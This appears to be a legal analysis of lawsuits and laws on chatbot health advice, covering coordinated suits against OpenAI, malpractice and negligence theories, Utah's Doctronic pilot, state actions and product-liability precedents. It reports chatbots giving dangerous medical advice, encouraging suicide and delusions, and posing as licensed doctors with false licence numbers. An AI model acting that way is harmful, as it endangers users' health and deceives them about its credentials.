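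The litigation grew out of cases about suicide and delusions. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. Seven more suits followed, and the lawyers in those seven asked for all eight to be coordinated. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants, product and expected defences, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently.

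Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which covers the original eight cases and four later ones. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The judge also paused all the cases until a permanent judge took over, and until then OpenAI could not use a demurrer to try to end a case early.

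By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No ruling on a demurrer or trial date had been reported.

It is unclear whether any of the four health-advice cases is among the 33. *Turner-Scott* and *Winters* are likely candidates because both are in San Francisco and the plaintiffs in both are represented by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the coordination request. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the group's earlier suits against OpenAI have joined the proceeding, and that the group expected four suits filed on 14 October to join too. One of those four, over the suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, has since joined.

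The *Winters* complaint also resembles those in the suicide cases. Its first four claims are the same as those in the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and parts of it appear to come from other suits. For instance, it argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, although Winters's case is mainly about missed blood clots. It also seeks damages under statutes for claims on behalf of people who have died. Plaintiffs can usually correct such mistakes by amending the complaint. But the health cases will need their own evidence on questions the suicide cases do not raise, such as whether a competent doctor would have found the clots in June.

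Joining would give health plaintiffs access to the evidence about GPT-4o that lawyers gather for all plaintiffs, such as how OpenAI tested it before release. But a ruling against the suicide plaintiffs on a shared question could also hurt the health plaintiffs, perhaps before a judge has looked closely at the medical facts.

A court elsewhere may address some of the shared questions first. In April 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit that overlaps with one of the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The order decided only whether the federal case should wait for the state one. State governments have also sued OpenAI, and some of their suits mention dangerous medical advice.

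No court has decided whether ChatGPT is a product when it gives health advice, whether giving that advice amounts to practising medicine without a licence, or whether OpenAI's warnings were adequate. Nor has any court found that ChatGPT's advice caused the injuries in these four cases. The Florida ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which accepted a chatbot as a product at an early stage of the case, does not bind California's courts. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims in the coordinated cases would probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

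## Whether a chatbot or its developer can commit malpractice

If a court treats ChatGPT as a service, an injured user has to prove carelessness, and for careless medical advice the natural claim seems to be malpractice. Neither *Turner-Scott* nor *Winters* makes that claim. It rests on four premises:

1. The user and the developer had a relationship like that of patient and doctor, so the developer owed the user professional care.
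2. The law measures that care by what a competent doctor would have done.
3. The chatbot's answer fell below that level.
4. The answer caused the injury.

Lawyers mostly argue about the last two when the adviser is a human doctor, but the first two are also in doubt when it is software.

### When remote advice creates a duty

A doctor's duty to a patient normally begins only when the patient seeks help and the doctor agrees to give it. Courts can infer that agreement from what the doctor does. The outcome of several cases has depended on whether a phone call was enough to create the duty.

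In *Adams v. Via Christi Regional Medical Center* (2001), a mother phoned the family doctor about her pregnant daughter's abdominal pain. He told her that such pain was not abnormal, and the daughter died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The Kansas Supreme Court held that the call was enough to establish a doctor-patient relationship, although the doctor had not seen the daughter for years. But in *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), where a paediatrician had phoned a specialist at home for an informal opinion on an injured child, an Illinois appeals court held that the specialist owed the child no duty because he had only advised a colleague who remained in charge.

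Minnesota's Supreme Court went further than Kansas in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient. The patient was not admitted and died of an infection. The court held that the doctor could owe the patient a duty without a doctor-patient relationship if he acted in a professional capacity and could foresee that she would rely on his decision.

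Variant A of the verapamil case resembles *Adams* more than *Reynolds*. The user describes their own medicines, gets an answer about their own situation and acts on it without a treating doctor as intermediary. The user's reliance is also easy to foresee. But in all three cases a physician heard about a particular patient and chose to respond, whereas nobody at the developer knew that the verapamil user existed. The developer can argue that it agreed only to supply software, not to take on patients.

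### Who would be the professional

The user cannot sue the chatbot itself, because only people and legal entities such as companies can be defendants, and a chatbot has no money to pay a judgment. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. California has since passed AB 316, which bars developers and users of an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*.

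The defendant would have to be the developer, but it is unclear what it means to hold a software company to a doctor's standard. A hospital pays when a doctor it employs is negligent, and a court could treat the chatbot's answers as if an employed doctor had given them. But the hospital rule is hard to apply here because a chatbot is not a person, and the rule depends on a person having been negligent.

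A malpractice claim could also rest on section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute. It requires anyone who undertakes to provide a profession's services to exercise the skill normal in that profession, unless they represent that they have more or less of it. That exception helps OpenAI, which describes its health feature as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It helps less when a company's marketing suggests professional skill. Doctronic, a health chatbot company, advertises "the world's #1 AI Doctor" but says on the same page that the system is not a licensed doctor and does not practise medicine.

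Even if a doctor's standard applies, a court would have to decide which kind of doctor to compare the chatbot with. Malpractice law compares a defendant with competent physicians in the same specialty who have similar resources. ChatGPT answers questions about heart drugs, rashes and pregnancy in the same conversation, and it cannot examine anyone.

### Three standards applied to the leftover pack

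A court that accepted that a duty of care existed could compare the answer in variant A with the conduct of a reasonable doctor, developer or AI system.

Under the doctor's standard, the user would almost certainly prove a breach. Etkin and Joralemon write that any prescriber would recognise the danger of combining Paxlovid with verapamil. A competent doctor would also have insisted on reviewing the verapamil dose first. How well the developer had tested the chatbot would not matter. The developer would therefore be close to strictly liable, but only for errors a competent doctor would have avoided. If doctors disagree, as they did about the asthma patient in the triage tests, the user could lose.

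Under the developer's standard, a jury would focus on the company's work rather than the chatbot's answer. It would ask whether the company had tested common drug combinations, connected the chatbot to an interaction database and fixed known errors. Researchers exposed this error in 2023, so a company whose chatbot still made it would have to explain why. The company also could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors tested no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did without them.

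The third standard compares the answer with the one a competent AI system would have given at the time. Yao's proposed version, the "Reasonable Agent", defines the developer's duty by four features of the system: it verifies constraints, says how well founded its statements are, confirms matters with the user as it goes, and keeps a log. In variant A, such a system might have asked about the verapamil dose and said whether it had checked a drug database. A simpler version would put the user's question to rival systems and count the correct answers.

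The choice matters most when a careful company produces a bad answer or a careless company produces one that its rivals would also have given:

| Facts in variant A | Reasonable doctor | Reasonable developer | Reasonable AI system (compared with rivals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful testing; rival systems get it right | Breach | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Careful testing; rivals make the same mistake | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
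| No testing of drug combinations; rivals make the same mistake | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach |

The developer's standard fits existing negligence law best, because negligence judges the conduct of people and companies. But a breach of it is also the hardest for a user to prove, because most of the evidence is in the company's files. Comparing rival systems would require far less of that evidence, but their answers vary with the wording of a question. The relevant models may also have been retired by the time of a trial, as GPT-4o has been.

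### Negligence without a professional relationship

A user can sue for negligence without showing that the chatbot or its developer should be treated as a doctor. In California, section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so courts start by presuming a duty. They make exceptions after weighing factors set out in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), including how foreseeable the harm was, how heavy a burden the duty would impose and whether the defendant could insure against the risk. Harm from wrong advice about medicines is plainly foreseeable. The developer has a better argument that the duty would be too burdensome, because its chatbot answers questions on any subject from hundreds of millions of people.

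California's Supreme Court held in *Flowers v. Torrance Memorial Hospital Medical Center* (1994) that ordinary and professional negligence are not separate claims, and that the circumstances determine how much care the defendant owed. A user could therefore call a doctor to testify that a chatbot's answer was dangerous without arguing that OpenAI is a doctor.

Even if a developer had no obligation to help a user, section 323 of the Restatement may require it to use reasonable care once it does. The section applies to anyone who undertakes a service, paid or free, that they should recognise is necessary for another person's safety. If they are careless, they are liable for physical harm when the carelessness increased the risk of that harm or the person suffered it by relying on the service.

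In variant A, reliance is the stronger ground. The user asked before taking the pills and took them because of the answer. To show increased risk, the user would need evidence that without the chatbot they would have asked a pharmacist or not taken the pills.

It is harder to prove what the developer undertook to do. A company that advertises a drug-interaction checker has undertaken to check interactions, while the developer of a general assistant that answers a question about verapamil has promised less. OpenAI's launch of a dedicated health feature weakens that distinction. A related rule, section 324A, covers services performed for one party that protect someone else. The negligent-undertaking claim against Sam Altman in *Winters* follows that pattern, since it concerns safety work he allegedly took charge of at OpenAI.

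### The case for extending malpractice law, and its price

Yao argues that courts should look at who controlled the plan. In some interactions the AI system supplies the advice and the human merely carries it out. Yao compares these to cases of professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, in which one person relies on another's expertise. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The verapamil user has a stronger claim to protection than those lawyers, because their profession required them to check the opinions they cited.

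DeVerna and colleagues argue that when a chatbot interprets symptoms or weighs treatments, it gives what society has long treated as medical guidance, yet it is not subject to licensing or malpractice liability.

One objection is that a doctor can examine the patient and follow up, while a chatbot has only what the user types. This objection is weak in variant A because the user supplied both drug names, and doctors on the phone face a similar limit. Cost is a more serious problem. A chatbot with millions of users will make some mistakes that a competent doctor would not, however carefully the company tests it. If the company had to pay for all of them, it might stop the chatbot from answering health questions, and people without a doctor would lose the most. Doctors also pay for rare mistakes, but their fees cover the insurance, and a free chatbot charges no fee.

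The malpractice label would also bring rules that mostly help defendants. A malpractice plaintiff usually needs a medical expert to establish what a competent doctor would have done, unless the mistake is obvious to a layperson. Ordinary negligence claims over chatbots will often need experts too, but those experts may be software engineers as well as doctors.

Malpractice claims also have shorter deadlines. California generally allows two years to sue for a personal injury, but a malpractice plaintiff has one year from when they discovered the injury, or should have, and no more than three years from the injury itself. Sam Nelson's parents sued 19 days before the first anniversary of his death. Scott Winters sued nine days after the first anniversary of his embolism, so OpenAI could have argued that he missed the malpractice deadline. He might have answered that he discovered ChatGPT's role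 only later.

California also caps malpractice damages for non-economic losses such as pain or the loss of a child's companionship. In 2026, the caps are $470,000 for an injury and $650,000 for a death. They don't apply to medical bills or lost wages. A cap would matter a great deal in *Turner-Scott* because the death of a 19-year-old student may involve little provable financial loss.

California's shorter filing deadline and damages caps for malpractice suits apply to licensed healthcare providers, and OpenAI is not one. If legislators extended malpractice liability to chatbots, developers would surely ask for the same protection. For most plaintiffs, ordinary negligence looks like the better claim, since they can use medical evidence without being subject to these limits.

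### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

The malpractice argument is much stronger when an AI system does a specific medical task under state supervision. Since January 2026, Doctronic has piloted an AI system in Utah that assesses prescription renewal requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to a year. The system may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

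Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed conduct in authorising these renewals. The agreement gives similar relief to a clinician who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. But it still lets injured people pursue any legal remedy against the company. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says it is unclear whether Doctronic would then bear the responsibility of the doctor who normally signs a prescription. Courts have not worked it out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", she told Marketplace for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

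Suppose a patient asks Doctronic to renew verapamil, which is on the list of renewable drugs, and mentions taking leftover Paxlovid, which is not. The system misses the interaction and renews the verapamil, and the patient collapses. The patient has much better evidence of a relationship than in variant A, because Doctronic verified their identity, took a medical history and sent a prescription to their pharmacy. The company also undertook to review all the patient's medicines for harmful interactions, in an assessment meant to mirror a licensed physician's reasoning. That is a clear undertaking under section 323 and a good argument for applying a doctor's standard of care.

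For now, however, a human doctor would share the blame. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the system has made it, and in the third they check only 5–10% of renewals each month. The pilot was still in the first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months of data, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors, who were Doctronic's own physicians, agreed with 91% of those recommendations, though the sample was small.

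In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic AI pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), reasoning that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. That defence will no longer apply once doctors stop reviewing each renewal in advance.

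A court would need to decide what a reasonable doctor does when renewing a prescription. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If customary practice sets the standard, a system that asks a full set of questions may exceed it. But the American Law Institute's first restatement of malpractice law, approved in May 2024, moves away from strict reliance on custom and towards reasonable care, according to Medical Economics (2025). Under that approach, a court could find the usual quick renewal careless.

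Doctronic also says it has malpractice insurance for the AI system. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the policy is meant to hold the technology to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. An insurance policy cannot do that, because courts and legislatures set the standard of care, and liability insurance pays only if the insured company owes money or settles. The policy suggests that at least one insurer thinks it can price the risk, which weakens the argument that a duty would be an impossible burden. The state agreement does not require Doctronic to carry such insurance, and the company's page on the programme, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), does not state the policy's limit or exclusions.

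Utah's malpractice statute could apply even though Doctronic's AI system has no licence. The statute defines healthcare providers more broadly than California's does and includes others who provide similar care, so the company might invoke its shorter deadline for suing and its cap on non-economic damages.

A court may never decide this question, because Doctronic's *Terms of Service* require individual arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out. An arbitrator would normally hear the verapamil patient's claim in private, and the decision would not bind a court in later cases.

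## Licensing and consumer-protection laws

Every state bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, and a company can break that ban without having a professional relationship with anyone. If the ban covers chatbots, an injured user might be able to rely on it without first persuading a court to treat a software company as a doctor. When Utah let Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions, the state had to promise not to act against the company for unlicensed conduct. No state is known to have made OpenAI a similar promise about ChatGPT.

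### What counts as practising medicine

State laws usually forbid people without a licence from doing a doctor's work or claiming to be a doctor. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes the state's Medical Practice Act, which bars unlicensed people from practising medicine, purporting to practise it or using titles such as "physician". In California, section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition without a licence. Section 2038 defines diagnosis as any attempt to establish whether a person has a disorder, by any method or device and "whether gratuitous or not", so being free or being software does not exempt a chatbot.

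Read literally, that definition would make it a crime to tell a friend that a rash looks like shingles. In practice, the law separates general information, which anyone may publish, from advice about one person's condition. New York's highest court applied this distinction to legal advice in *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), a well-known ruling that let a non-lawyer keep selling a book about avoiding probate because the book did not advise any particular reader.

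A pharmacology textbook is on the safe side of that line because its author tells every reader that ritonavir raises verapamil levels without knowing anything about the individual reader. An online symptom checker is harder to classify. Its list of possible conditions depends on what the user enters, but two people who give the same answers get the same list, so its maker can call it an interactive textbook. A chatbot that has read the user's records comes very close to doing what a doctor does on the phone if it uses their verapamil dose and latest blood pressure to tell them they can start Paxlovid tonight.

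The answer in variant A of the verapamil case may or may not meet the definition. The user asked about their own medicines, but a reference table could also contain the sentence "there is no interaction". Some allegations in the lawsuits fit the definition better. Scott Winters says ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, which sounds like a diagnosis under section 2038. The parents of the woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her medication. California lets unlicensed practitioners offer some alternative treatments if they disclose that they have no licence, but section 2053.5 withdraws that protection from anyone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug.

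### From a licensing breach to compensation

A prosecutor can charge someone who practises without a licence, and a medical board can ask a court to stop them, but neither step pays the patient's hospital bill. To get compensation, the patient can use the breach to prove carelessness in a negligence claim, as Winters tries to do with negligence per se. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that the defendant was careless if four things are true:

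1. The defendant broke a statute.
2. The breach caused the injury.
3. The injury was of the kind that the statute was meant to prevent.
4. The injured person was one of those it was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person would have done to obey the law. In variant A, the user would easily meet the last two conditions, because licensing laws exist to protect patients from unqualified advisers. If the user could also establish the first two, they would not need the developer's testing records to prove carelessness. Careful testing alone might not rebut the presumption, since testing a chatbot does not give it a licence.

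The second condition is a problem because lacking a licence does not make advice wrong. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical licence. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, and that she had to show the treatment itself fell short of professional skill. The legislature later changed that rule, and unlicensed practice that causes an injury in New York is now enough evidence of negligence for the case to reach a jury. Elsewhere, a user may still have to prove that a competent doctor would have answered differently. That would be easy for verapamil, but harder where doctors disagree.

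Developers can also object that licensing laws were written for people. Only a human can go to medical school and hold a medical licence, so a legislature that wrote "any person" decades ago was probably not thinking of software. But the defendant would be the company, and the law generally treats companies as persons. *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary from the law firm Duane Morris, says licensing laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people. No court has ruled on whether they apply to a consumer health chatbot, and the constitutional protection of speech may limit how far a state can enforce them.

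Many licensing statutes give injured people no right to sue, but plaintiffs can still use them in other claims. Under negligence per se, a plaintiff sues for negligence and uses the statute only to prove the breach. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break other laws, even if those laws give them no right to sue.

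The unfair-competition claim is a poor way to recover the cost of an injury. A court can order the company to stop the practice and return money it took from the plaintiff, but it cannot award damages. A subscriber might get their fees back. A user on the free plan with a $40,000 hospital bill would recover none of it, because OpenAI never received that money. The claim is more useful to plaintiffs who want a court to change the product, as Winters and Sam Nelson's parents do.

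### New laws on posing as a professional and on giving advice

Several states have written laws specifically for chatbots. Some restrict the advice a chatbot can give. Others forbid it from posing as a licensed professional, and a developer could comply with these without correcting any medical errors.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce the state's existing bans on false professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids an AI system or its advertising from implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

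The verapamil answer put someone in hospital, but it would not break this law because it did not claim a false credential. The developer would have broken the law if the chatbot had signed its answer "Dr Patel, cardiologist", even if the answer had been correct. A user relying on the law to prove negligence per se would have to show that the false credential contributed to the injury, perhaps by persuading them not to check with a pharmacist.

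OpenAI could also use AB 489 to argue that the older ban on unlicensed practice does not cover AI developers, because if it did, legislators would not have needed a new law to extend the title rules to them. Plaintiffs could reply that legislators clarified the title rules and left the ban alone. AB 489 expressly preserves any other remedy the boards already had.

Illinois went further, but only for mental health. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, which the developer of a general assistant would probably invoke as a defence.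 The state can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to its licensing department.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois along with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban on AI therapy would not cover a question about heart medication.

New York considered a much broader rule. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have made a chatbot's owner liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covered medicine, law and several other professions, and would have let injured users sue for their actual damages. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and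 professional practice began.

In May 2026 the New York State Senate amended the bill so that it covers only impersonation. The new version removes the right to sue, though the bill's title still refers to "liability for damages". Only the attorney general could enforce it, seeking up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The companion bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is similar but does not require that the operator knowingly permitted the impersonation.

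Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, before either house had passed it. If it does not pass by the end of the year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Law | Bans posing as a professional | Bans the advice itself | What an injured user could claim under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older licensing laws | Yes | Yes, if it amounts to practising medicine | Usually nothing directly; may support a negligence claim |
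| California's AB 489 | Yes | No | Nothing directly |
| Illinois's therapy law | Bans advertising or offering AI therapy | Yes, for therapy | Nothing directly |
| New York bill, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Actual damages |
| New York bill, as amended | Yes | No | Nothing directly |

Only the original New York bill would have given the verapamil user a new claim for compensation, and the user would still have had to show that the answer amounted to practising medicine.

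### The suits against Character Technologies

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 under its long-standing licensing law. The company's Character.AI service lets users create and talk to fictional characters. According to the state's petition, an investigator chose a character called "Emilie", described as a doctor of psychiatry, and said he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked about medication, it said its remit as a doctor included assessing whether that could help. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

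The petition is based on the title and the false licence number, and does not allege that the advice was wrong or that anyone was harmed. Pennsylvania's law does not require proof of injury. The state wants an order to stop the unlawful practice, and the Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction to apply during the case. The state has not asked for money, so users would receive nothing. Even if Pennsylvania won on these facts, courts would still have to decide whether interpreting symptoms counts as practising medicine when the chatbot is identified as software.

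Other services have the same problem as Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of doctor characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. All five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. Users of these companion and role-playing services may ask for a fictional doctor, so the test is weak evidence of how often a general assistant would do the same.

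Kentucky has sued the same company, Character.AI, under the state's consumer-protection law. Kentucky alleges that the company exposed minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), so the case is less directly about health advice. The law allows the state to seek an injunction, civil penalties and the return of money consumers paid because of a violation, none of which compensates for a physical injury.

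### The suits against OpenAI

The states suing OpenAI mostly rely on consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses from deceiving the public. A state can therefore focus on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, without having to prove that it practised medicine.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI can cite its on-screen warning and its statements that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. A court would have to decide whether the warning and statements corrected the impression the advertising gave.

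Florida's evidence on health advice is weaker than its argument about advertising. The complaint cites the Oxford trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues as showing that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. But that trial measured the conclusions people reached after using a chatbot, and the models were much better at naming conditions when tested without users. The complaint also states as fact that ChatGPT told Sam Nelson it was safe to combine kratom with Xanax. The source for this claim is a news article about his parents' lawsuit, so the complaint adds no independent evidence.

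Florida wants the court to stop the alleged deception, hold Altman personally liable and make OpenAI remedy a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They cite dangerous medical advice as one of several examples, alongside encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. State consumer-protection laws typically allow injunctions, civil penalties and refunds.

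These suits could cost OpenAI far more than the four private health cases. They follow Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state alleges the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Texas also asks the court to bar minors from ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence, and require a court-appointed expert to approve new models. The expert's review could affect health advice the most if it included tests for medical errors.

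Injured users are unlikely to get much money from any of these suits. Civil penalties go to the state, and refunds are worth little to people who used ChatGPT for free. Florida's consumer-protection statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, and the Texas statute excludes most claims for bodily injury. A settlement could include a fund for victims, but the states would have to negotiate one.

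The suits may help injured users mainly by producing evidence. State lawyers can demand OpenAI's records of what it tested and which medical errors it knew about, and some of those records may become public at trial. Someone suing over a drug interaction could then use them to argue that OpenAI knew about the problem and failed to fix it.

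## Product liability for chatbot advice

Under strict product liability, an injured user would not need records showing that OpenAI was careless, but would have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective.

### Products, services and information

Many courts start from section 19 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", as quoted by Bexis (2023), a defence lawyer who blogs under that name. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even when sold commercially. A chatbot is not tangible, so it could qualify only under the same test as electricity.

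In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that a pharmacist who fills a prescription provides a service, so the pharmacy was not strictly liable for a dangerous drug. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does a pharmacist's job when it answers a question about verapamil. But a pharmacist serves one customer at a time, while OpenAI releases the same model to hundreds of millions of people, much as a manufacturer ships identical pressure cookers. Lanphear, writing for defence lawyers, explains that courts were long reluctant to call software a product because it is intangible and companies often license it or give it away, but she says this view is eroding.

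The law also separates products from information. A cookbook whose cover gives off toxic fumes is a defective product. But courts have generally refused to apply strict liability when a recipe calls for a poisonous leaf, because the complaint is about the information rather than the physical book.

The best-known case on this point is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which is unrelated to *Winters v. OpenAI*. Two enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. Sneed (1991), writing for the court, reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not, and that strict liability for ideas would deter people from sharing them. The readers suggested a narrower rule covering only how-to books about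 dangerous activities, but the court thought that line impossible to draw. The opinion also cites failed product claims over health advice, including one by a nursing student who had tried a textbook's constipation remedy and one over a reader who died from complications of a diet book's plan.

Courts have, however, treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a California appeals court did so for a chart that failed to show the highest ground near a landing site. Sneed accepted such rulings because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use one. He added that software that fails to produce the result for which it was designed might also count as a product. The court did not have to decide that point, but it is useful to people suing over software.

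A chatbot's drug-interaction answer falls somewhere between the chart and the book. A cardboard wheel that let a patient line up two drug names and read off the result would look a lot like the defective chart if the maker misprinted the entry for verapamil and Paxlovid. A chatbot gives the same result in a sentence, but it is harder to describe as a technical tool because it also writes poems and discusses politics. In another chart case, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1983), the court stressed that the maker mass-produced its charts, and contrasted them with data that a business supplies under an individually tailored arrangement. That distinction supports both sides, because OpenAI mass-markets ChatGPT but the chatbot tailors its answers.

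The most awkward precedent for injured users may be *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), about a tool that scored the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial. New Jersey's product liability statute does not define "product", so the federal appeals court used section 19, as the American Law Institute notes. It held that the tool was not a product, partly because information and recommendations are not products. A chatbot's medical advice is also a recommendation. But the court also relied on the lack of commercial distribution, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT, even on the free plan, is not distributed commercially.

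These decisions carry different weight in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are. *Winter* was a federal court's reading of California law, so state judges may disagree with it. *Fluor* binds California trial judges, but they can read it as applying only to charts. Trial judges have differed over apps. Kuhl (2023), in *Social Media Cases*, rejected strict product liability claims against social media platforms but let negligence claims continue. A few weeks later, McLaughlin (2023), in *Argast vs Uber Technologies*, ruled that alleging the Uber app is a product was enough to survive a demurrer. Neither ruling binds Judge Schulman in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

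### What the court decided in *Garcia*

Chatbot plaintiffs most often cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots that played fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service.

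Judge Anne Conway looked at how other courts had treated apps, because Florida law does not define "product." In one Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The court let the claim proceed because it concerned how the app worked, not any idea the app conveyed. Conway sorted Garcia's allegations the same way. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent content.

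The judge held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expression within it. The harmful conversations still mattered, in her view, because they would not have been possible without the alleged design defects. That reasoning favors plaintiffs, since almost anything a chatbot writes depends on some design choice.

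Conway also let Garcia continue her claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. Under Florida law, a company that makes a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the company played a substantial role in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. If a start-up's health app ran on another company's model and got the verapamil question wrong, the user could sue the model's developer as well as the start-up, but would need evidence that the model was defective or that its developer helped build it into the app. The developer would not be liable merely for publishing technology that others copied.

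In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal its ruling immediately (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

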